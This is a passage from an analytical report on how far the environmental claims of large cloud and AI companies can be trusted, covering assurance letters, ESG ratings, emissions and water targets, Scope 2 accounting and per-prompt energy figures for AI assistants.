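The evidence on assurance of companies' own environmental figures is more encouraging. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) describes a study of about 4,000 sustainability reports by 750 large US companies, carried out by Stanford accounting professor Brandon Gipper and his colleagues. The share of reports with outside assurance rose from 16% in 2010 to 46% in 2020. The researchers built a model that predicts a company's emissions from its industry and level of production, and measured how far the reported figures strayed from the prediction. By this measure, assurance improved Scope 1 figures by 26% and Scope 2 figures by 34%, and more thorough assurance improved them more. Reports from 42 other countries showed the same pattern, which was stronger where the law required assurance.

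A figure close to the model's prediction isn't necessarily true, because an unusually efficient company's figure should be far from it. Companies that volunteer for assurance may already keep better records, although the stronger results in countries with a legal duty make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The most likely explanation is that assurance catches honest mistakes. Gipper's team found that companies used the process to repair their accounting and correct earlier years' numbers. The plants in Gujarat had a different problem, because both they and their auditors knew what result the plants wanted.

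Readers also have trouble finding out what a reviewer has checked. For an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Donna Carmichael, Kazbi Soonawalla and Judith Stroehle searched the reports of the 100 largest companies on the London stock market in 2020 and 2021. They found that 73 had bought assurance, usually limited assurance. Management chose which figures the reviewer would see. The house-builder Taylor Wimpey published nearly 100 sustainability measures, and outsiders had checked three of them. Experian, a credit-reporting company, marked its four assured measures with a tiny letter "A" in tables that ran over 11 pages. The investment company 3i twice reported reasonable assurance of its emissions when its reviewer had given only limited assurance, and later corrected this. Avast, a software company, said it had commissioned an outside audit of its emissions but told the researchers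 that the letter was confidential. The paper maker Mondi did better, obtaining reasonable assurance of its energy use and its Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

In principle, a reviewer that approves bad figures should lose its reputation and then its clients. *Sustainability Assurance* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2025) gives three reasons why this discipline is weak. Investors who enjoy holding a "green" share may prefer not to look closely. Most investors lack the skills to check environmental data. When a false figure hides harm to other people that doesn't reduce the company's profits, investors lose nothing by believing it. If a data centre takes more water from a small town than its owner admits, for example, the harm falls on the residents, who have the strongest reason to doubt the reviewer but no say in appointing it.

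### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors often use a single score instead of the separate figures. Rating agencies grade companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and a good grade looks like the result of an outside check. If the agencies all measured the same thing well, their grades would agree.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at 0.92. The researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, which let them split the disagreement into three sources:

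- Scope: the agencies consider different things. One counts a company's lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement: the agencies consider the same thing but use different indicators. To judge how a company treats its workers, one looks at staff turnover and another at labour lawsuits.
- Weight: the agencies give the same things different importance in the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so investors cannot resolve the disagreement by re-weighting the scores to suit their own values. The study also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that graded a company well in one category tended to grade it well in others, possibly because its overall impression of the company influenced its separate judgements.

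Rating agencies could easily disagree in this way about cloud companies, because one might judge their climate record by market-based emissions and another by the much higher location-based total. A high ESG grade is therefore weak evidence for a particular public-benefit claim. Assured data would help the agencies only where they and the reviewer use the same definition.

### What Alphabet's assurance letter covers

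Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes a letter that shows how much a single check can establish. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, dated 22 June 2026, gives limited assurance of selected figures for 2025, under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. As is usual at that level, the firm concluded only that it knew of no material changes needed for the figures to meet the stated criteria.

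| Indicator | Figure for 2025 | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 emissions | 86,100 tonnes | GHG Protocol |
| Scope 2 emissions, location-based | 15.1 million tonnes | GHG Protocol |
| Scope 2 emissions, market-based | 2.8 million tonnes | GHG Protocol |
| Scope 3 emissions, nine categories | 15.9 million tonnes | GHG Protocol |
| Carbon dioxide from biofuels and food crops | 45,100 tonnes | GHG Protocol |
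| Total energy consumption | 44.0 million megawatt-hours | Part of a Global Reporting Initiative standard |
| Electricity procured from renewable sources | 100% | Alphabet's own method |
| Water withdrawal, discharge and consumption | 14.7, 3.8 and 10.9 billion gallons | Definitions in the letter's appendix, with no outside standard named |

The appendix also breaks down the emissions and electricity by region and gives water figures for 40 named data-centre locations, a level of detail that few public documents about AI infrastructure contain. The location that used the most water, Council Bluffs in Iowa, used about 1.3 billion gallons.

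Alphabet's 100% renewable figure depends on the criteria used to calculate it. Alphabet adds up the renewable power it bought under contracts anywhere in the world, a small amount it generated on its own sites, and the renewable share of the grids that supply it, then divides by its total electricity use. Grid power that was already renewable makes up 10.6 million of the 43.6 million megawatt-hours, or about a quarter. A second table in the same appendix allocates renewable power to the regions where Alphabet used electricity, and there it covers 83% of use worldwide and only 15% in Asia Pacific. Ernst & Young's conclusion applies to both calculations, because each follows the method that Alphabet describes. A reader who sees only "100% renewable" would not guess that the same conclusion also covers the 83% figure.

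Alphabet's Scope 3 figure is less reliable than it appears in the table. More than half of it is a combined figure for capital goods, such as servers and new buildings, and the use of sold devices. Alphabet merges the two for business confidentiality, and says that only about 7% of the combined figure uses suppliers' own data. Ernst & Young warns that Scope 3 rests on many estimates and management assumptions.

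The letter excludes Alphabet's environmental ambitions and its progress towards them, which are the claims that most interest the public. It also excludes everything else in the company's annual environmental report and in its submission to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental data. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) opens with two figures that are not on the assured list: more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy contracted in 2025, and 58 million tonnes of emissions avoided. The list also has no figures for water replenishment or energy used per AI prompt, and it does not separate AI from Google's other services. Its water figures cover data centres that Alphabet owns or fully leases, but not buildings it shares with other tenants.

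Google is open about the limits of the assurance. *Alphabet’s 2026 (FY2025) Environmental Indicators Assurance Letter* (2026), its web page introducing the letter, says that the assurance covers "specific environmental data". But someone who reads that the company's environmental data has outside assurance could easily assume that this includes the 58 million avoided tonnes.

Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Ernst & Young is also the company's financial auditor. The firm already knows Alphabet's systems, has a large reputation to protect, and is required by professional rules to be independent. But it also has a valuable client to keep, and environmental assurance is probably a small part of its work for Alphabet. Readers cannot tell from the letter how these pressures balance out.

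### What ISSA 5000 changes

Reviewers have so far used a mixture of standards, many of them written for other purposes. In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published ISSA 5000, a general standard for assurance of sustainability information. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies reviewed under it will start with their 2027 figures. Any qualified reviewer, including the engineering consultancies that do much of this work, can use it for limited or reasonable assurance under any reporting framework.

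The standard would improve several practices the Oxford researchers criticized. Before accepting a job, the reviewer must decide whether the criteria are suitable and whether the engagement has a rational purpose, which gives it grounds to refuse figures picked to flatter the client. It must assess where material errors are likely, including deliberate ones, and investigate more deeply for reasonable assurance than for limited assurance. It must also read the unassured material in the same document and consider whether it conflicts with the assured figures. Its report must make clear which level of assurance applies to what. Reviewers who are not accountants must follow ethical rules at least as demanding as the accountants' international code.

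Under ISSA 5000, companies still choose and pay the reviewer, and in most countries they can still buy limited assurance. The standard also doesn't bind everyone. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's figures under American standards, so a US company could keep using those unless it opts in to ISSA 5000 or a regulator requires it. ISSA 5000 should make reviews more consistent, but the Gujarat auditors already had a standard sampling procedure, and many ignored it because their clients preferred the results they got without it.

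### What to ask about a check

An approval deserves less weight if the company could have replaced the reviewer after an unwelcome result. This probably matters more than who pays, since plants still paid for their audits under Gujarat's statewide scheme. Random yearly assignment would suit a cloud company badly, because a new reviewer needs time to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A regulator or an industry body could appoint a reviewer for, say, five years at a set fee, and the company could not end the contract early. Duflo and colleagues also note that reputation works better as a check on reviewers in a market with a few large firms, like the big accountancies, although they think recent US history shows that reputation alone is not enough.

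A third-party check supports only the claims within its scope. Alphabet's assurance letter provides limited assurance for the figure of 10.9 billion gallons of water consumed. It also provides limited assurance for "100% renewable", but only as the result of Alphabet's own formula. It does not support the claim of 58 million avoided tonnes. Readers can sort any company's claims this way by comparing its advertisements with its assurance letter, provided that the company publishes the letter.

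Access matters because reviewers can only test what they can see. The engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney and take another sample. Electricity and water use are even easier to check, because meters record them and the utility has a copy of the bill. Checking a per-prompt energy figure would require the developer's server logs, and audits of AI safety practices depend even more on what the company agrees to show. Forecasts and claims of avoided emissions are harder to check because no record exists of what would have happened otherwise. For these, the reviewer should at least choose the comparison independently, or wait until others can test it.

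Finally, a bad finding has to have consequences for the company being checked. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants slightly over the limit had less to fear and changed little. A company that buys assurance voluntarily can respond to a bad finding by correcting the figure or by dropping the check. The medical-equipment maker Smith & Nephew last had its sustainability figures verified in 2017, and it would not tell the Oxford researchers why it had stopped. A legal duty to have figures checked, like the one California has written for large companies' emissions, prevents companies from dropping the check. Where there is no such duty, the most visible sign that a reviewer has found something is a restatement, in which a company changes figures it has already published. A company that has never restated a figure in years of fast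 growth has either kept unusually good records or had a lax reviewer.

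## Have the cloud companies moved towards their climate and water targets?

All four cloud companies now emit more greenhouse gas than they did when they set their climate targets. The main targets, shown below, are due in 2030 or later, so no company has missed one yet. Meta was the last to publish its 2025 results, on 19 November 2026.

| Company | Climate target | Base year | Latest year | Change |
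|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Carbon negative" by 2030, with emissions cut by more than half | About 12.9 million tonnes (2020) | 20.3 million tonnes | +58% |
| Google | Emissions cut in half by 2030, and net zero | About 8 million tonnes (2019) | 14.5 million tonnes | Over +80% |
| Amazon | Net-zero carbon by 2040 | About 51 million tonnes (2019) | 80.8 million tonnes | +58% |
| Meta | Net zero across its value chain in 2030 | 5.7 million tonnes (2021) | 11.9 million tonnes | +107% |

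The companies prefer these totals, which count their power contracts and certificates. Microsoft's latest year ended in June 2025. For the first three companies, the base-year figure is the latest total divided by the published change.

Microsoft's emissions rose by 25% in one year and are now roughly 58% above the 2020 baseline, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. Microsoft also promised in 2020 to cut emissions by more than half by 2030, in an announcement quoted in *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026). It would now have to cut them by more than two-thirds in about five years, then remove more carbon from the air than it still emits. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) lists 29 removal projects added in 2025, which the company expects to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, or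 about 1.5 million tonnes a year. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) put its earlier removal purchases at nearly 30 million tonnes. Even if the 45 million and 30 million tonnes don't overlap, together they equal less than four years of emissions at the latest rate.

Google's emissions rose by 18% in 2025, the largest yearly increase it has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). To meet its target of halving its 2019 emissions by 2030, Google would have to cut its current total by more than 70%. Amazon has until 2040 to meet its target, so its rising emissions are weaker evidence of whether it will succeed. But *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the company's sustainability chief said the increase would continue for years.

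Meta's emissions grew fastest, by 45% in 2025, and it is the only one of the four to say it may move its deadline. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that its executives say they are "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date.

Much of the growth in emissions comes from building and equipping data centres. Meta's emissions from capital goods, such as servers and new data centres, rose by 58% in 2025. Amazon's supply chain emissions, which make up 76% of its footprint, grew by 20%, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. A company's construction emissions could fall quickly if it stopped expanding, but its finished data centres would keep using electricity and their servers would need replacing within years.

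### How the measures and the wording changed

Google tracks progress towards its target with what it calls an "ambition-based" footprint, which was about 14.5 million tonnes in 2025. The three scopes in the figures that Ernst & Young reviewed add up to about 18.8 million tonnes, 30% more. With location-based Scope 2 emissions, the sum would be about 31 million. Brandt (2026) explains in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the ambition-based figure leaves out part of Scope 3 and subtracts certificates that the GHG Protocol does not currently recognise. According to ESG Dive, the omitted part includes some food and other purchases that Google considers "peripheral" to its core operations. The certificates cover some of its suppliers' electricity and some aviation fuel.

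A company can reasonably set a target for part of its emissions, provided that it measures the base year in the same way. Google does, so the rise of more than 80% is a fair comparison. Comparing figures from different years' reports can be misleading, however. In its 2024 report, Google gave its total emissions for 2023 as 14.3 million tonnes. That figure covers more of its supply chain than the 14.5 million tonnes for 2025, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that emissions had barely changed.

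The narrower measure does not always make Google look better. It rose by 11% in 2024, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026), while Computer Weekly reported a 6.2% rise in Google's total emissions across all three scopes.

The wording of the targets has softened too. Google's 2024 report had a heading "Net Zero Goal". Brandt now calls the same target a "moonshot" and says that Google was clear from the start that its moonshots were "intentionally aspirational". This is partly right, since in 2020 Google did use the word "moonshot" for its other target, to run on carbon-free power in every hour of the day. Meta's website now calls its net-zero and water goals "big bets designed to guide our strategy", a phrase that does not appear in the list of goals in Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report Executive Summary* (2025). Microsoft's 2026 list of its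 commitments mentions "reducing emissions" but not the promise to cut them by more than half. Outsiders can still test these targets because the dates and most of the numbers remain, but each change makes it easier for the company to defend missing them.

Meta's supporting targets were already much weaker than its main one. It aims for net zero in 2030, yet it allows its Scope 3 emissions to be as high in 2031 as they were in 2021, about 5.8 million tonnes. If it cut them no further, it would need carbon credits for 5.8 million tonnes a year to reach net zero. In 2024 it used credits for 50,000 tonnes, according to Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Another supporting target, a 42% cut in Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions, covers about 58,000 tonnes, or 1% of its 2021 total. Meta also aims to enable at least two-thirds of its suppliers to set emissions targets in line with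 climate science by the end of 2026.

Amazon has long promoted its carbon intensity, the emissions per dollar of revenue, which can fall while total emissions rise. If revenue grows by 50% and emissions by 40%, for example, intensity falls by about 7%. GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* notes that even this measure rose in 2025, for the first time since 2019, which means that emissions grew faster than revenue. Amazon has since added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity, but a per-unit target does not limit total emissions.

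Companies also revise past figures. Amazon first reported 2024 emissions of 68.25 million tonnes and now reports 69.5 million. Microsoft's older figures imply 2020 emissions of about 11.9 million tonnes, and its newer ones imply about 12.9 million. A higher baseline makes later growth look smaller, but such revisions are often legitimate, because a company that improves its method should apply it to earlier years. Some changes are also too small to matter. For example, in 2024 Meta began to subtract certificates from several Scope 3 categories under its own criteria, which lowered its Scope 3 total by about 116,000 tonnes, or 1.4%. It published both versions.

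Microsoft made the change with the largest effect, and it raised the company's reported emissions. In its 2025 financial year, Microsoft paused its purchases of unbundled certificates from existing renewable plants, which would have run whether or not it paid. According to S&P Global (2026), critics have long called buying such certificates greenwashing. Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose about tenfold, and their share of its total emissions rose from nearly 2% to 13%. This accounts for more than half of the 4.1-million-tonne increase in its total emissions. Its other emissions rose by about 11%. Some of the Scope 2 increase came from higher electricity use, but the market-based figure combines this with the effect of the pause. Location-based emissions are a better guide to the trend, because certificates do not affect them.

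Microsoft still says that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. Both statements can be accurate, because a yearly match can count renewable power bought anywhere in the world, as Alphabet's does, whereas the Scope 2 rules require certificates from the market where the company used the electricity.

### The dispute over Scope 2

The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, instead of over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and its owner buys certificates for 80 gigawatt-hours of wind and solar power. The wind and solar farms generate more than the site needs in some hours and much less in others, so only 65 of the 80 gigawatt-hours are generated when the site can use them.

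| Method | Electricity that counts as grid power | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100 gigawatt-hours | 40,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 20 gigawatt-hours | 8,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 35 gigawatt-hours | 14,000 tonnes |

For some companies the change would be large. In 2024 Meta reported Scope 2 emissions of 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method and 5.97 million tonnes by the location-based method. If 65% of its electricity were matched hour by hour, it would have to report roughly 2.1 million tonnes.

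Google supports hourly matching, and in 2025 it began to use "granular" certificates, which record the hour of generation. Microsoft has similarly promised to match all the electricity it buys with zero-carbon power "100 percent of the time" by 2030. Supporters expect hourly rules to steer money towards batteries, geothermal plants and nuclear power, which can supply electricity when wind and solar fall short. Such rules would suit Google, which has already spent years preparing for them.

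Amazon and Meta, by contrast, were founding members of the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that wants to credit clean power for the emissions it prevents, wherever it is built. A wind farm that replaces coal power prevents more emissions than one on a grid that is already fairly clean. Opponents of a strict hourly rule also say that it would raise costs and drive smaller buyers out of the market. Brandt acknowledges that the hourly certificates are scarce and that their market will take time to grow.

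A company that takes credit for prevented emissions could report a negative total even if gas plants supplied its data centre at night. If the 80 gigawatt-hours came from a wind farm that displaced coal power emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the company could claim to have prevented 72,000 tonnes, which is 32,000 more than the data centre's location-based emissions. The calculation also depends on judgements about which plants would have run otherwise and whether the wind farm would have been built anyway, and over-credited forest projects relied on judgements of the same kind.

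Hourly matching is the better test of a statement about a company's power supply, because meters record both electricity use and generation. It does not show that a purchase added clean power, since a company could match every hour with an old nuclear plant. The argument for crediting prevented emissions is stronger for deciding where to spend money on clean power. Neither proposal would change a company's location-based emissions total.

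### Water

All four companies promise to return more water than they use, but define this differently. Microsoft compares replenishment with withdrawal. Google compares it with freshwater consumption and aims for 120% by 2030. Amazon's promise covers its data centres. Meta aims to restore 200% of the water it consumes in regions of high water stress and 100% in regions of medium stress.

Google's water projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, which is 78% of its freshwater consumption but about 71% of its total consumption of 10.9 billion gallons. Alphabet's total excludes seawater, so the non-freshwater part is probably mostly reclaimed wastewater. Leaving that out is defensible, because reusing wastewater takes less from drinking supplies. But a reader who applied the 78% to total consumption would overestimate the replenishment at 8.5 billion gallons. Google replenished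 52% of the water it withdrew, which is the measure Microsoft uses.

Google also changed its measure of water risk. For 2024, it said that 72% of its freshwater withdrawals came from sources at low risk of depletion or scarcity. For 2025, Google reports on its website that 87% came from sources at low or medium risk. The second figure is higher partly because it includes medium-risk sources, so the two figures do not show an improvement.

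Microsoft reports that in its 2025 financial year it replenished more than 14 million cubic metres of water, exceeding its withdrawals for the first time. This is the clearest progress towards any of the targets, and it is measured against withdrawals, the most demanding denominator. Microsoft will have to repeat it as it builds more data centres. It also says that global volumes are "not enough" and that it will put more emphasis on the watersheds where it operates. Restoring a wetland in one river basin does not help a town that shares an aquifer with a data centre in another. The credited volume is an estimate, because it depends on how much water would have been lost without the project.

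Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% in 2025 even though its consumption in highly water-stressed regions rose by 24%, as Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*. Meta also estimates that power plants consumed 37% more water to generate its electricity. Harder reports that none of the other large technology companies discloses such an estimate.

The share of its water use that Meta restored depends on whether the total includes the water consumed in generating its electricity, and whether renewable power contracts reduce that amount. In 2024 Meta consumed 3.1 billion litres directly and restored 6.5 billion, about twice as much. Generating its electricity consumed an estimated 72 billion litres more, and the restored water was 9% of the combined total. Meta would subtract 67 billion litres for the renewable power it contracted, because wind and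 solar farms use little water, which raises the share to 79%.

The index appears to contain at least one mistake. For 2021 it lists 162 million litres consumed by data centres and 2,406 million by offices. The same two numbers appear lower in the index as consumption in regions with and without water stress, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows. Anyone calculating a trend for Meta's data centres from 2021 would wrongly find an eighteenfold rise.

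Amazon is the hardest to judge. It reported that its data centres' water efficiency improved by 33%, according to ESG Post's *Amazon reports emissions rise despite carbon efficiency gains*. But a site that uses a third less water per unit of computing still uses more in total if its computing grows by more than about half. Potasznik quotes environmental advocates who object that Amazon's water goal leaves out the water used by power plants, and the same objection applies to Google's and Microsoft's goals.

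### The companies' reply

The companies acknowledge that their emissions have risen, but say that they are buying clean power, that their data centres are becoming more efficient, and that their emissions would otherwise be far higher. They also blame slow grid connections and permits. These delays are real, but the companies knew about them when they chose how fast to build.

Google signed agreements in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of clean power, which Brandt says could power a country the size of Greece once the plants are running. Greece used about 48 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Google used 43.6 in 2025, so one year's contracts would supply roughly as much electricity as the company uses in a year. This is a serious effort, but Google's electricity use grew by 37% in 2025, and at that rate it would rise by another 48 terawatt-hours in less than two and a half years. Some contracted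 plants are also not running yet. Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts, and less than half of it is generating.

New gas plants could cancel out much of the benefit. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units, totalling more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centres. If they ran 60% of the time and emitted 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for an efficient gas plant, they would release about 10 million tonnes a year, compared with 11.9 million for Meta's whole reported footprint. Under the present Scope 2 rules, Meta could buy enough certificates to report almost none of the plants' emissions.

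**Efficiency.** Google's data centres use 9% as much energy on cooling and other overheads as on computing, against an industry average of 54%. A Google site therefore needs about 29% less electricity than an average one for the same computing. However, Google has little overhead left to cut. Even if it had eliminated all of it in 2025, its electricity use would still have grown by about 26%. Further savings have to come from more efficient chips and software, which also make computing cheaper and so encourage people to use more of it.

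**Avoided emissions.** Google estimates that its measures avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 and that its ambition-based footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. These figures are consistent, since adding 58 million tonnes to the footprint of 14.5 million gives 72.5 million, five times the footprint. But the estimate assumes that Google would have done the same amount of computing without these measures, and a company with much less efficient machines could not have afforded so much computing. Google also counts steps taken in the ordinary course of business, so the total probably includes improvements it would have made anyway to save money.

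Google's clean-power purchases lower its reported Scope 2 emissions by 12.3 million tonnes, the difference between its location-based and market-based totals. If Google's estimate of 58 million tonnes credits clean power in a similar way, most of it comes from efficiency, where the comparison is weakest. Ernst & Young did not review the estimate.

Microsoft makes a more modest claim. It estimates that it would have emitted 34 million tonnes instead of 20 million without four measures, the main one probably being carbon-free electricity. The gap between Microsoft's factor of 1.7 and Google's factor of five probably has more to do with which measures each company counted than with how differently they acted. Even if both estimates are right, neither counts towards a target, because the companies promised to emit less than they did in 2019 or 2020, not less than they would otherwise have emitted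 in 2025.

Brandt goes further and says that Google's results "prove it's possible to decouple our rapid operational growth from our carbon footprint". The evidence is a 2% fall in Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions, which make up 15% of the fuller total. In the same year, Google's supply-chain emissions grew by 25% and its ambition-based footprint by 18%. Google's own figures therefore contradict Brandt's claim, which is easier to test than the 2030 targets because it is about the present.

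### Potasznik's comparison of five companies

Potasznik, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, has made the most direct attempt to compare AI companies' environmental claims with their conduct. The study covers the four cloud companies and OpenAI in four areas: mineral extraction, energy, water and pollution. Potasznik compares company statements with journalism, academic research and the companies' own data, looking for "press release ethics", in which a company reassures the public and then quietly backtracks. Potasznik finds this behaviour in 15 of 17 verdicts and "tendencies" towards it in one. The remaining verdict, on Microsoft's energy use, is neutral.

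Potasznik's best findings concern products. Amazon publicised a Kindle e-reader with a battery made from 100% recycled cobalt, but recycled material made up at most 18% of the device. Microsoft's 2025 report described a recycling company it had invested in as already "enabling" the reuse of critical minerals, although that company did not plan to open its first commercial plant until 2026. For each case, Potasznik found a second document that anyone can check.

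Other verdicts are less secure. Potasznik sets no threshold for what counts as backtracking, and several judgements depend on tone, such as the one about Google's use of "enter" to introduce a three-year-old cooling strategy. Potasznik also quotes one article saying that Amazon's emissions had tripled since 2019 and another saying they had risen by 33%, without noting the conflict. Amazon's totals support the 33% figure. Finally, Potasznik takes Google's statement that 72% of its freshwater came from low-risk sources to mean that the rest came from high-risk ones, overlooking the medium-risk category.

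OpenAI staff had told users that the company ran on 100% renewable energy because it used Microsoft's data centres. Potasznik replies that Microsoft's renewable pledge "was certainly not met since their emissions went up between 2020 and 2025". This is the study's weakest inference, because a company that got all its electricity from its own wind farms would still emit more in total if it bought more servers and concrete. In Microsoft's 2024 financial year, purchased energy made up only about 2% of its market-based emissions, so the total could rise a long way even if Microsoft matched all its electricity use with renewable energy. The study rated Microsoft's energy claims neutral.

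Records showing that Microsoft bought less renewable power than it used would disprove the claim. Its reliance on certificates from existing plants means the match does much less for the climate, though it does not disprove the claim. That smaller benefit is a better reason to doubt the OpenAI staff's statement. Microsoft's yearly match also covers all its customers together, and OpenAI has not published its own electricity total to compare with renewable purchases.

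## What does an energy or water figure per prompt show?

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water (about a third of a millilitre). He did not explain how OpenAI calculated these figures.

Google published its figure two months later, along with its method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines that run the Gemini assistant and divided their electricity use by the number of prompts (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). They estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide.

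The French developer Mistral used a different unit, a 400-token answer from its assistant Le Chat. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives the footprint of one such answer as 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and 45 millilitres of water, with no electricity figure. The consultancy Carbone 4 says in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that it did the analysis for Mistral with support from the French environment agency, and that two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, audited it.

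In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found per-query figures from only these three developers. The newer figures come from outsiders. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

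| Figure | Value | What it describes | Counted | Left out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh, 0.3 mL | "Average" query, not defined | Not stated | Not stated | None published |
| Gemini, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh, 0.26 mL, 0.03 g | Median text prompt | Chips, host computers, idle machines, cooling; chip manufacture in the carbon figure | Training, networks, users' devices, water used at power plants | None; Google staff wrote the paper |
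| Le Chat, July 2025 | 45 mL, 1.14 g | 400-token answer | Serving and hardware manufacture | Training, users' devices | Resilio and Hubblo |
| Free chatbots, July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Reply to a 100-word message | Serving and a share of development | Water and carbon | Outside estimate without company data |

### How the boundary moves the result

Google's paper calculates the energy used by a median prompt with two different boundaries. The narrower one counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, and gives 0.10 watt-hours. Across all its data centres, the chips use 0.14. The processors and memory around them add 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand add 0.02, and cooling and power conversion add 0.02, for a total of 0.24. Google could truthfully have published the 0.10 figure instead. Only 7 of the 132 energy values in Bahi's database cover all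 four components.

Google's and Mistral's figures exclude training, and Altman did not say whether his includes it. Including training requires guessing how many prompts a model will answer before its developer retires it. If training took 50 gigawatt-hours, it would add 0.5 watt-hours to each of 100 billion prompts, but only 0.05 to each of a trillion. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query in 2025, excluding development. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6, which includes development, suggests that development roughly doubles the figure, though the two estimates may also differ in other assumptions.

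Google's water figure has a much narrower boundary than its energy figure. It covers only the fresh water that its data centres consume for cooling, which Google calculates by multiplying the machines' electricity use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out the water that power plants consume. In Meta's accounts for 2024, that water was about 23 times what Meta's own sites consumed. Yet Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 millilitres as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 millilitres. The 45 is Mistral's figure, which includes impacts from making the hardware. The 50 comes from university researchers who also count water consumed at power plants, as Llopis-Garcia (2026) explains in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*. Some of the difference therefore comes from what each study counted,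 but nobody outside Mistral can say how much, because Mistral has not published a breakdown of its figure.

The carbon figure for a prompt depends on the accounting method. Google used a market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits its clean-power purchases. At the location-based rate in the same paper, 345 grams, the electricity for a median prompt would emit 0.083 grams. Adding 0.010 grams for making and supplying the hardware would bring the total to about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure. Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams, which also uses location-based electricity, is still about twelve times higher. The remaining gap could come from different models, hardware or answer lengths. Google has not published the length of its median prompt or answer.

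### Why a median hides the heaviest use

The median prompt is the one in the middle when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Multiplying its energy use by the number of prompts does not give total energy, because the median does not reflect how much energy the most energy-intensive prompts use. That calculation requires the mean, which is total energy divided by the number of prompts.

To get Google's median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. In the invented example below, an assistant runs on three models, and its owner moves 6% of all prompts from the medium model to the small one.

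| Model | Energy per prompt | Share of prompts before | Share of prompts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 Wh | 45% | 51% |
| Medium | 0.24 Wh | 40% | 34% |
| Reasoning | 3.00 Wh | 15% | 15% |
| **Median by Google's method** | | **0.24 Wh** | **0.10 Wh** |
| **Mean** | | **0.59 Wh** | **0.58 Wh** |

The median falls by 58% and total energy by about 1%. If the reasoning model's energy use then doubled, the median would not change. Google reports that its median fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Its paper lists smaller models among the causes, so some of that fall could come from a switch of this kind. Google has not published the mean, which is needed to check this.

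The paper justifies using the median because a few long prompts, and a few models with little traffic, distort the mean and vary a lot over time. This is a good reason to use the median when telling someone how much energy a typical prompt uses, but the median doesn't help anyone estimate Gemini's total electricity use.

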